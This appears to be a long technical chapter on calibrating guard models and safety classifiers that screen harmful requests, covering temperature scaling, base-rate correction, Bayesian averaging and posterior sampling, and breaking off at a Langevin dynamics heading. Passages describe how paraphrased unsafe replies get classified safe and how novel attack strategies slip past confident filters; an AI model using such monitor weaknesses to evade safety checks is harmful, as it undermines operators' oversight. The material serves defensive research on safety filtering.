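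Even a confident verdict can depend on wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that one guard model gave the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. They also paraphrased, several times each, replies that six guard models had confidently classified as unsafe. Depending on the model, 36% to 75% of these replies had at least one paraphrase that was classified as safe. Fewer than 1% of the confident "safe" verdicts changed under paraphrasing. Training the models to give all paraphrases of a reply similar probabilities reduced ECE by up to 40% and required no new labels.

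### General-purpose models against dedicated guards

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model to judge requests. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six of these models with four guard models. The six are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from 2024. The test used about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. About half of the items are harmful, so a model cannot score well by flagging everything or nothing. The general-purpose models' confidence averaged 94%, but they were correct only 74% of the time on average.

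Some of the models made opposite mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. These tendencies partly depend on the prompt. The models chose between answers (A) and (B), and when Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the more common type of mistake changed in four of 12 tests.

For the comparison with guard models, Hu left out one benchmark about everyday ethics, which guard models are not meant to judge:

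| System | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis-Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The guard models raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses. The ECE comparison is less clear than it looks, partly because Llama-3.1-8B does so badly. Without it, the general-purpose average would fall to about 17%, close to Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. WildGuard and Aegis-Guard had lower ECEs, but each had trained on data that overlap with one of the benchmarks.

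Hu also tested having a model decide only the requests it was most confident about and leave the rest to a human reviewer. When the general-purpose models sent the less confident half to the reviewer, their average error rate on the remaining half fell from 26% to 15%. The error rate of Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six, fell from 13.6% to 7.3% when it sent the least confident fifth, and to 4.4% when it sent half. OLMo-2-7B improved only from 32.2% to 24.7% when it sent half, despite having nearly the lowest ECE of the six.

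For all six models, the models' own confidence ratings from 1 to 10 were better calibrated than the probabilities of the answer letters, but the probabilities were better at ranking errors. These probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, so Hu could not compute an ECE from them for gpt-5.4-mini, the newest model in the comparison.

The abstention results are encouraging, but few operators can have people review half of all requests. The benchmarks were also not designed to test entirely new attack strategies, and reviewers never see an attack that the classifier labels safe with high confidence.

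### Adjusting the probabilities after training

If a classifier's probabilities are wrong in a regular way, a developer can correct them without retraining it. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested on neural networks in 2017, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature:

$p = 1/(1 + e^{-z/T})$

The developer runs the classifier on a labelled validation set, records the logits, and finds the value of $T$ that gives the lowest log loss. The classifier then uses that $T$ for every later request. A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. With $T = 2$, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the probability of harm drops from 0.98 to 0.88.

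Temperature scaling keeps the sign of the logit, so no verdict changes if the threshold is 0.5. Verdicts can change at other thresholds. The question about household cleaners had a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12, so a filter with a threshold of 0.25 allowed it. At $T = 2$, its probability is 0.27 and the filter blocks it, unless the developer also adjusts the threshold. The order of the requests stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot improve the choice of which half to send to a reviewer.

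Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The developer gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". Any preference for either word is presumably bias. The developer then divides the probabilities for each real request by the recorded ones and rescales the results to sum to 1. This adds the same constant to every request's logit, so it can change verdicts.

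Batch calibration works the same way but estimates the bias from the average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled requests. It therefore assumes that harmful and benign requests are about equally common in the batch.

Liu and colleagues tried all three methods. Their average ECE on requests was:

| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
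|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

Contextual calibration helped five of the six models slightly and made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, which is arguably correct rather than a bias. The method divides the safe and harmful probabilities by 0.995 and 0.005, which multiplies the odds of harm by 199 and raises a 10% probability of harm to 96%. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on the two datasets with only harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a mostly benign dataset.

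Batch calibration increased the average ECE of every model on requests. It does worst when one class dominates, and in real traffic nearly all requests are benign. If the average predicted probability of harm were 0.1%, the method would correct this as if it were a bias and multiply the predicted odds of harm by about 1,000.

### Why temperature scaling worked in one study and not in the other

Temperature scaling barely helped the guard models in the table, but Hu found that it reduced the ECE of the six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Gemma-2-9B's ECE, for instance, fell from 16.9% to 3.7%.

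One difference is the validation data. Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which the benign ones resemble harmful ones, and applied that temperature to all the other datasets. On XSTest, Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks, chose the temperature on a random half, and tested it on the other half, so the validation and test data came from the same mix of benchmarks.

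Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of matching data separately. They chose new temperatures for the three Llama Guard models on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix and tested them on its test part. The first Llama Guard's ECE fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% for the temperature from XSTest. Llama Guard 3's fell from 20.5% to 16.4%, compared with 20.4%. Matching data clearly helped, even with only 100 examples, but it reduced ECE by a factor of at most 1.4. The improvement in Hu's study was much larger, so the validation data explain only part of the difference.

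The studies also used different kinds of models. Hu pooled the benchmarks, so overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another. Liu and colleagues capped the temperature $T$ at 5, but five of Hu's six models needed a higher value, including one that needed 9.

The guard models' mistakes may also be harder to correct with a temperature because they are one-sided. On the WildGuardMix test requests, the first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.4% of the benign ones. Given the class sizes, these rates imply that about 93% of its "unsafe" verdicts were correct, but only 67% of its "safe" verdicts. A calibrated model would be much less confident when it answers "safe" than when it answers "unsafe". A temperature reduces the confidence of both verdicts by the same rule, so it can't calibrate both unless their logits already differ in the right way. Adding a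 constant to the logits could help, but the developer would need matching labelled data to choose it.

### When harmful requests are rare

Even a perfectly calibrated probability becomes wrong if harmful requests are much rarer in use than in the data used for calibration. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a balanced set and gives a request a 0.99 probability of harm. In the balanced set, requests with this score include 99 harmful ones for each benign one. In real traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, there are 9,999 benign requests for each harmful one. The same score then comes with 99 harmful requests for every 9,999 benign ones, and the probability of harm is

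$99/(99 + 9999) \approx 0.0098$

or about 1%. In general, if a share $\pi_0$ of the calibration data and a share $\pi$ of real traffic is harmful, the corrected logit is

$z' = z - \ln\frac{\pi_0}{1 - \pi_0} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$

For balanced calibration data, the middle term is zero. The correction gives:

| Probability on balanced data | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
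|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If one in 10,000 requests is harmful, a score calibrated on balanced data must reach 0.9999 before the request is as likely to be harmful as benign. Few test sets are large enough to show whether a classifier can distinguish 0.9999 from 0.99. A developer who also uses a temperature chosen on balanced data has to apply it before correcting the score for the base rate. For example, a score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.6 and gives a corrected probability of 1%, but if the temperature lowers that logit to 2.3, the corrected probability is 0.1%.

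The correction does not change which requests rank highest, and an operator may still want to block a request with a 1% probability of serious harm. But it requires an estimate of how common harmful requests are, and that rate can change, for example when someone starts an automated attack. It also assumes that harmful requests in deployment resemble those in the calibration data and are only rarer. Adjusting $\pi$ cannot correct for a new attack strategy, which breaks this assumption.

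### Whether one temperature can repair overfitting

Temperature scaling addresses overconfidence, which is only one of the faults that overfitting can produce. In the earlier example with a single marker, the classifier gave marked requests a logit of 10 when the correct value was 2.2. A temperature of about 4.5 fully corrects this, but to find it, the developer needs validation data that includes some benign marked requests. A random split of the original collection has none, so the procedure would choose a lower temperature and make the classifier even more confident.

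Temperature scaling also can't correct for memorised examples or shortcuts, because it divides every logit by the same number. Suppose a classifier gives the same high confidence to familiar and unfamiliar requests, but classifies 98% of the familiar ones correctly and only 50% of the unfamiliar ones. If 10% of the validation set is unfamiliar, the best temperature gives every request a confidence of 0.932, the average accuracy. The validation ECE is then zero, although the confidence is too low for familiar requests and much too high for unfamiliar ones. If attackers switch entirely to the unfamiliar kind, confidence stays at 0.932 while accuracy falls to 50%.

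Ambiguous requests cause a related problem. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) studies classifiers that fit their training data perfectly even though the classes overlap, meaning that similar inputs can have different labels. The question about household cleaners is an example. A classifier that fits every label can be as confident about these inputs as about clear-cut ones, and a single temperature can't lower its confidence on only the ambiguous ones. The paper proves that temperature scaling performs worse as the overlap grows, while a modified form of Mixup, which trains on blends of examples and their labels, does not. Its experiments used synthetic data and images, and nobody appears to have repeated them with guard models.

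Choosing the temperature on familiar data can worsen results on unfamiliar data. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), temperatures chosen on ordinary photographs worsened the results of two image classifiers on corrupted photographs, though they helped combinations of more than three classifiers.

*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) proposes predicting a separate temperature for each input. In principle, this lets a classifier be less confident about unfamiliar requests. But the temperature predictor has to recognise such requests from something other than the final logit, and it can also overfit if it is trained on the same few attack strategies.

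## Bayesian averaging and whether it prevents overfitting

Temperature scaling adjusts a single fitted classifier. But when the training set is small, many parameter settings usually fit the same attacks about equally well and give different predictions for the next request. Bayesian averaging combines the predictions from all of these settings, weighting each by how plausible it is given the training data.

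### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let $\theta$ stand for the classifier's parameters and $D$ for the labelled training data. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each parameter setting:

$p(\theta|D) = \frac{p(D|\theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, is how plausible the developer considers a parameter setting before seeing the data. The likelihood, $p(D|\theta)$, is the probability that a classifier with those parameters gives to the labels in the training set. If the examples are independent, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. The posterior, $p(\theta|D)$, is how plausible the setting is after seeing the data. The denominator, $p(D)$, is the same for every setting and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

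For a new request $x$ with unknown label $y$, the law of total probability gives the averaged prediction:

$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,\theta)\, p(\theta|D)\, d\theta$

This assumes that the training data add no information about $y$ once $\theta$ is known, and that a new request without its label does not change the posterior. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a language model, so developers approximate it with a limited number of classifiers.

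Ordinary training keeps only one value of $\theta$. Minimising the log loss finds the value with the highest likelihood, and adding weight decay finds the value with the highest posterior probability under a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

### A marker seen 20 times

Suppose a marker, such as a particular role-play opening, appears in 20 training requests, all of them harmful. Let $\theta$ be the share of requests with this marker that are harmful. The likelihood is $\theta^{20}$, which is highest at $\theta = 1$, so maximum likelihood gives the next request with the marker a 100% probability of being harmful. If that request is benign, the log loss is infinite.

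Now take a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The posterior is proportional to $\theta^{20}$, and the averaged prediction is

$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^{20}\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{20}\, d\theta} = \frac{1/22}{1/21} = \frac{21}{22} \approx 95.5\%$

A share of 100% is still the most plausible value, but 95% and 90% are plausible too, and they pull the average down. In the earlier example with a single marker, where 10% of marked requests in use are assumed to be benign, the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.351 per marked request, close to the minimum of 0.325.

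The protection weakens as similar data accumulate. After 2,000 marked requests, all harmful, the averaged probability of harm is 99.95% and the loss in use is 0.76. Averaging accounts for how few examples there are, but not for the way the developer collected them, which left out benign requests with the marker.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An averaged probability can be near 0.5 because the classifiers disagree or because each one gives a probability near 0.5. Suppose red-teamers wrote all the harmful training examples as fiction. One classifier has learned to flag fiction, another has learned to flag dangerous content, and both fit the training set equally well. For a novelist's harmless request, the first gives a 0.99 probability of harm and the second 0.01, for an average of 0.5. For the question about household cleaners, both might give 0.5, because some people who ask it mean harm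 and others don't.

The novelist's request involves epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, because a few benign stories in the training set would rule out the first classifier. The question about cleaners involves aleatoric uncertainty, which remains no matter how much data the developer collects, unless the request includes more context.

Entropy can separate the two. For a probability $p$, it is

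$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln(1-p)$

It is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats at 0.5. (A nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms.) The entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar{p}$ measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual classifiers' predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference measures epistemic uncertainty:

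$H(\bar{p}) - E_\theta[H(p_\theta)]$

Here $p_\theta$ is one classifier's probability, and $E_\theta$ is an average weighted by the posterior. The difference is never negative, because the entropy curve bends downward, and it is zero only when all the classifiers agree.

| Classifiers averaged | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gives 0.99, one gives 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
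| Both give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Marker example, before any data | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Marker example, after 20 harmful requests | 0.955 | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.019 |

In the marker example, 20 observations reduce the epistemic uncertainty to a tenth of its original size. But it reflects only disagreement among the classifiers being averaged. If they had all learned to flag fiction, the novelist's request would show almost no epistemic uncertainty.

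### Why averaging ought to work

The idea that averaging prevents overfitting goes back at least to Buntine (1991). *Learning Classification Trees* derives a method for decision trees that uses smoothing and averaging instead of the usual pruning, which cuts a tree back so that it does not fit noise.

The argument for it is short. Suppose the averaged probability of harm is $\bar{p}$ and the classifier reports $q$ instead. Its expected log loss, according to the posterior, is

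$-\bar{p} \ln q - (1 - \bar{p}) \ln(1 - q)$

which is lowest when $q = \bar{p}$. So if the posterior is right, no other prediction from the same data has a lower expected loss. *Peirce in the Machine* (2024) states the general version, in which averaging minimises the expected loss over the possible true parameters. A classifier that fits the training set by luck does no great harm, because many others that fit equally well outvote it. The conclusion depends on four premises.

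Bayesian averaging can help only if the set of classifiers contains a good one. The posterior gives the probability of each classifier relative to the others in the set, so it can't show that all of them are poor. If no setting of a small filter's weights can recognise harmful requests hidden inside a harmless-looking structure, averaging over every setting won't catch them either.

The prior must also be sensible. Hansen, in *Bayesian Averaging is Well-Temperated*, notes that averaging gives the best possible generalisation if the prior matches the distribution that the true parameters come from, and that the situation is less clear if that distribution is unknown. With few examples, the prior matters a great deal. For the marker, a convenient family of priors works like $a$ harmful and $b$ benign requests added to the data, so that after $n$ harmful requests the average is $(a + n)/(a +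 b + n)$:

| Prior belief about the marker | $a$ and $b$ | After 20 harmful requests | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always harmful or nearly always benign | 0.1 each | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| Any share equally plausible | 1 each | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Probably close to half and half | 10 each | 75.0% | 95.5% |

None of these three priors is absurd, and a developer can't tell from the 20 examples which one is right. If the developer holds the first, averaging gives almost no protection against overfitting.

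The third premise is that the likelihood is correct. This requires that the assumed rate of labelling errors is right, that the examples are independent, and that the training data represent the requests the classifier will receive. Distribution shift violates the last condition.

Finally, the developer must compute the integral accurately. *Bayesian Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers with Applications to Mass Spectra Classification* (Bellón, Cerquides and Grosse, 2013) used classifiers simple enough to average exactly. On standard public datasets, exact averaging gave better probabilities than maximum likelihood but the same error rate. The probabilities also improved on mass spectra, where there are few examples and many variables. These are not safety classifiers, but the result fits the marker example, in which averaging changes the confidence but not the verdict.

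### Averages that overfitted

Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, used rule sets (classifiers made of if-then rules) to test whether Bayesian averaging prevents overfitting. He compared it with other ways of combining rule sets, including bagging, which trains each rule set on a random resample of the data and gives all of them an equal vote. Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error rates, which he attributed to a marked tendency to overfit.

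*Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) reproduces his figures for 26 small public datasets, on subjects such as medical diagnosis and credit. The mean error rate was 23.1% for a single classifier, 21.3% for bagging and 23.5% for Bayesian averaging. Bayesian averaging did worse than bagging on 19 datasets, better on five and equally well on two. It did worse than the single classifier on 15.

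Three years earlier, Domingos's *Why Does Bagging Work?* isolated the effect of the weights. He drew 25 resamples of each training set and learned a rule set from each. He then combined the same 25 rule sets both with equal votes and with votes weighted by posterior probability under a uniform prior. He measured errors by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Every version of posterior weighting did worse than equal votes on a large majority of the datasets. Results were similar with 10, 50 or 100 rule sets.

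The formula for the weights explains why. Domingos assumed that each label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. A rule set that classifies $s$ of $n$ training examples correctly then gets a weight proportional to

$(1 - \epsilon)^s\, \epsilon^{n-s}$

One fewer training error replaces a factor of $\epsilon$ with a factor of $1 - \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 10%, that multiplies the weight by $0.9/0.1 = 9$. Suppose one of 25 rule sets makes slightly fewer errors than the other 24, which are tied:

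| Fewer training errors | Weight relative to each other member | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 27% |
| 2 | 81 | 77% |
| 3 | 729 | 97% |

The multiplier does not depend on the size of the training set. With 2,000 examples, a difference of three errors changes accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, yet it is enough to give one of 25 rule sets nearly all the weight in the average. That rule set is also the one that fits the training data most closely, whether because it is a better classifier or by chance.

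Domingos checked whether training error was itself misleading. In 22 of the 26 datasets, rule sets with fewer errors on their training data also tended to make fewer errors on the remaining data. So it was reasonable to give them more weight, but the formula gave them far too much.

Twenty-five fitted rule sets may approximate the integral poorly, which may explain some of the result, but probably not all of it. *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction* (Domingos, 1997) also reports tests that averaged over every possible rule of a given kind. The result was typically the same as using the single best rule, even though the data were noisy and the samples small to medium-sized.

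Nearly all the weight can also go to the wrong classifier. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) gives an example in which the data should strongly favour one of two models, but in about one experiment in 50 the posterior overwhelmingly favours the other. Averaging the posteriors from many resampled datasets reduced this to about seven experiments in 100,000, and in those cases the preference for the wrong model was milder.

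### Minka's reply

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, argued that Domingos had found a misuse of the method, not a flaw in it. Each posterior weight is the probability that a given classifier generated all the labels, assuming that exactly one of the candidates did. With little data, it is unclear which one did, so the weight spreads over several candidates. As data accumulate, the weight concentrates on one. Minka calls this "soft model selection".

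Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and to class "x" otherwise. The only classifiers available are the circles, each of which labels everything inside it "o". An equal vote of the three is right every time. But the circles are not quite symmetrical, and the top one makes slightly fewer mistakes, so Bayesian averaging gradually moves all the weight to it. Accuracy on new points therefore falls as the training set grows. He adds that even if two classifiers had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the second would eventually get all the weight.

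The circles violate the first premise because no single circle generated the labels. *Dynamic Online Ensembles of Basis Expansions* (2024) describes the same behaviour as a strength when one of the models is true, because the weight then settles on that model.

Minka's remedy is to apply Bayesian averaging to weighted combinations. Each way of weighting the three circles is a candidate, and the posterior over these candidates converges on the equal vote. Monteith and colleagues tested this on 50 datasets. On each one, they trained ten decision trees, formed 59,049 weightings of them, and averaged over the weightings according to their posterior probabilities.

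| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Single tree | 17.6% |
| Bayesian averaging of trees | 18.4% |
| Bagging | 17.2% |
| Boosting | 16.4% |
| Bayesian averaging of combinations | 16.1% |

Boosting trains each new tree mainly on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. The results support Minka's explanation, but the differences are small, and only two of the winning method's four leads were statistically significant. Three datasets account for about 85% of the gap between ordinary Bayesian averaging and bagging. On one of them, Bayesian averaging was right only 31% of the time, compared with 60% for bagging. On most of the others, the two methods performed about equally.

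### Where averaging helped

If posterior weights mainly reflect uncertainty about which classifier is best, averaging should help most when that uncertainty is large. *Classification Using Bayes Averaging* found that averaging rule sets significantly improved accuracy on eight datasets and that, in general, learning several models helps most where many rules look equally good.

In *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, Davidson and Fan deliberately increased uncertainty by flipping 20% of the training labels in five public datasets. They then compared two approximate forms of model averaging with bagging and boosting. Both forms of averaging had lower error rates than bagging on all five datasets. On a wine dataset, for example, their error rates were 26.4% and 26.7%, compared with 34.3% for bagging. They also had lower error rates when the researchers removed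 a non-random tenth of the training examples, which is a mild form of distribution shift.

Neither of the study's methods computes posterior weights for its members. One builds decision trees with randomly chosen splits and averages their probabilities equally. The other trains trees on artificial datasets drawn from a simple model of the real data. The study is therefore good evidence for averaging the probabilities of varied classifiers, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian weights that Domingos criticised.

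A small red-team collection resembles these favourable cases in one respect, which is that the weight doesn't collapse onto one classifier. Many classifiers can fit the collection without error, and Domingos's formula gives them all the same likelihood, so their relative weights come entirely from the prior. The average can help against a new attack only if the prior gives weight to classifiers that ignore the shortcuts in the collection.

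### Averaging with the option to abstain

Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004), in *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers*, proved a result that does not require any classifier to have generated the labels. They consider a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that output a label without a probability. Each rule $h$ gets the weight $e^{-\eta \hat{\epsilon}(h)}$, where $\hat{\epsilon}(h)$ is its error rate on the training set and the developer chooses $\eta$. For a new request, the algorithm compares the total weight of the rules that answer "harmful", $W_1$, with that of the rules that answer "benign", $W_0$:

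$\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{W_1}{W_0}$

If the result is far enough from zero, the algorithm gives whichever answer has more weight. Otherwise it abstains, and the operator can send the request to a person.

The weights favor rules with fewer errors much less strongly than Domingos's do. With 1,000 rules and 2,000 training examples, one setting the theory allows multiplies a rule's weight by about 1.1 for one fewer error and by 1.3 for three fewer, compared with 9 and 729 above. This makes the vote stable, meaning that a different training set of the same size would rarely reverse it.

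If the best rule in the set has an error rate of $\epsilon$, then, with suitable settings:

- the probability of a wrong answer is at most about $2\epsilon$, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows and does not depend on the number of rules
- the probability of abstaining is at most about $5\epsilon$, plus a term that also shrinks with more data but grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

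Freund and colleagues give an example of the result they hope for, in which the best rule has an error rate of 1% and picking the rule with the fewest training errors would give 5%. Ideally, the averaged classifier would abstain on about 4% of inputs and be wrong on about 1%. Overfitting would still occur, but it would lead to abstentions instead of confident mistakes. If the algorithm averaged over every possible rule, it would abstain on every request it had not seen in training. Operators can measure the abstention rate on unlabelled traffic, which is plentiful.

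The factor of 2 can actually occur. Suppose all the rules are right except on a fraction $2\epsilon$ of requests, and slightly more than half of the rules are wrong on each of those. Each rule then has an error rate of about $\epsilon$, but the vote is wrong on all of those requests, so its error rate is $2\epsilon$.

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that new requests come from the same distribution. An attacker with a new strategy violates the second assumption, and if all the heavily weighted rules rely on the same shortcut, they will agree on the wrong answer and the algorithm won't abstain. At least one rule must also have a low error rate, or the bounds are too high to be useful. For 1,000 rules and 95% reliability, the paper's formula requires more than 17,000 examples to guarantee the result on abstentions. For a small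 red-team set, the theorem therefore supports the general approach but gives no usable numbers.

Abstention also covers only epistemic uncertainty. Freund and colleagues describe a set of 100 rules in which one has an error rate of 10% and the others have error rates above 20%. After a few hundred examples, the best rule outweighs all the others together, so the algorithm never abstains, even on the 10% of cases that rule gets wrong. The algorithm would need a separate calibration step to report that error rate.

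### Near-duplicate attacks

The likelihood multiplies one factor per training example, which is correct only if the examples are independent. Red-team examples often aren't, because many come from the same template. If every example appears $k$ times, the posterior becomes

$p(\theta|D) \propto p(\theta)\, p(D_1|\theta)^k$

where $D_1$ is the data without the copies. The copies contain no new information, but the posterior narrows as if the developer had collected $k$ times as much data.

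The 20 marked requests show how much this can matter. With a uniform prior, the correct posterior depends on how many of them are independent. The last column gives the value that the true share of harmful requests exceeds with 95% probability:

| Origin of the 20 requests | Independent observations | Averaged probability of harm | Share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unrelated requests | 20 | 95.5% | 87% |
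| Four templates, five copies of each | 4 | 83.3% | 55% |
| One template, 20 copies | 1 | 66.7% | 22% |

A developer who treats 20 copies as 20 observations will put the probability at 95.5% when the evidence supports 66.7%. Real examples from one template differ somewhat, so the right probability usually lies between these two figures. The earlier estimate was that 2,000 examples from five strategies are equivalent to about 22.5 independent ones. If all 2,000 had the marker, the averaged probability would be 99.95% with a count of 2,000 and 95.9% with a count of 22.5.

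Copies of an attack also make the weights concentrate faster on a few classifiers. At an assumed noise rate of 10%, missing one attack cuts a classifier's weight by a factor of 9 relative to a classifier that catches it. If the training set contains 20 copies of that attack, the factor is $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, which effectively removes the classifier from the average. That classifier may have ignored the template's wording and might have done better on other attacks. Its disagreement with the remaining classifiers would have served as a warning by adding epistemic uncertainty, which disappears when the classifier is removed.

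A simple correction is to raise the likelihood to the power $n_{eff}/n$, where $n_{eff}$ is the effective sample size and $n$ is the actual one. This widens the posterior without changing which parameters have the highest likelihood. For the 2,000 examples, the power is about 0.011, so one fewer training error multiplies a classifier's weight by only 1.025 instead of 9. The correction is as rough as the estimate of $n_{eff}$. A more detailed model could give each strategy its own parameters and estimate how much strategies vary, but five strategies provide little data for estimating that variation.

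The same applies to synthetic attacks. *Rapid Response* generated thousands of attacks, all variants of a few observed ones, in one case only six. A developer who computes a posterior from such a set should train on all the attacks but use an effective sample size much closer to six than to 6,000.

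## Drawing samples from the posterior

The marker example needed only a one-line integral because the likelihood was a power of a single parameter. The integral is harder for real classifiers. Even in logistic regression, the likelihood is a product of one sigmoid per training example, and each sigmoid depends on all the weights. No formula gives the integral of that product times a typical prior. In a neural network, the logit inside each sigmoid is a complicated function of millions of weights. Summing over a grid doesn't work either, because ten values for each of a linear probe's 4,097 parameters would make $10^{4097}$ points.

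Monte Carlo averaging replaces the integral with a sample. The developer draws $S$ classifiers at random from the posterior, with parameters $\theta_1$ to $\theta_S$, and averages their predictions:

$p(y|x,D) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y|x,\theta_s)$

The formula has no posterior weights because plausible classifiers already turn up more often in the sample.

### How many samples are enough

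Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across the posterior, of the probabilities that classifiers give to one request. The average of $S$ independent samples then has a typical error of

$\sigma/\sqrt{S}$

so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Suppose an operator blocks requests with at least a 1% probability of harm, and the exact average for some request is 2%. If the classifiers nearly agree, with a $\sigma$ of 0.01, ten samples give an error of 0.003 and the filter almost always blocks the request. But the 2% could also arise because 2% of the classifiers give a probability near 1 and the others give a probability near 0. Then $\sigma$ is 0.14, and the results are much worse:

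| Samples | Typical error | Chance that the request passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.044 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.5% |

Ten samples will usually include none of the classifiers that recognise the attack ($0.98^{10} = 0.82$). Developers would normally draw one set of samples and keep using it, so a request that passes once will pass every time.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

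Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples by repeatedly changing a parameter setting. The rules for these changes ensure that, in the long run, the chain of settings visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The methods need the posterior only up to a constant factor, so they don't require the unknown $p(D)$.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC, takes its rules from mechanics. Define the height of a landscape as

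$U(\theta) = -\ln p(D|\theta) - \ln p(\theta)$

Plausible classifiers lie in the valleys, and the current classifier is a ball that rolls without friction. Each round has three steps:

1. Give the ball a random velocity $v$, drawn from a standard normal distribution for each parameter.
2. Follow its motion for $L$ small steps of size $\Delta$. In each one, change $v$ by $-\frac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$, move $\theta$ by $\Delta v$, and change $v$ by $-\frac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$ again, using the slope at the new position.
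3. Accept the final position $\theta'$, with velocity $v'$, with probability $\min\{1, \exp(U(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}|v|^2 - U(\theta') - \frac{1}{2}|v'|^2)\}$. Otherwise, count the old position again.

Exact motion would conserve energy, and the sampler would accept every move. The final accept-or-reject step corrects for the error from simulating the motion in finite steps. The developer discards the early rounds, called the burn-in, and keeps the rest as samples.

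HMC takes a lot of compute because each small step needs the slope over the whole training set, so one round takes about $L$ passes through the data. Larger steps would reduce $L$ but lead to more rejections. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues made the steps 50 times larger in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5%. Path length also matters, because a short path ends near where it began and a badly chosen long one can fold back on itself (*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a widely used version of HMC, sets the path length automatically.

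Successive samples are correlated, so 1,000 of them may give only as much information as 100 independent ones. $S$ in the error formula should be this effective sample size. Developers also run several chains and compute $\hat{R}$, which compares the spread across all chains with the spread within each. A value near 1 means that the chains have similar distributions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) accepts a fit only if $\hat{R}$ is below 1.01, the effective sample size is at least 100 and there are no divergences, which are signs that the sampler's motion was simulated inaccurately.

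Samples can pass these checks and still misrepresent the posterior. The posterior can have several modes, and a chain may never leave the one it starts in. If all the chains start in the same mode, $\hat{R}$ can be close to 1 even though they miss the others. Some modes are harmless duplicates, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions, so it makes sense to check whether the chains agree on predictions as well as on weights.

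### Langevin dynamics

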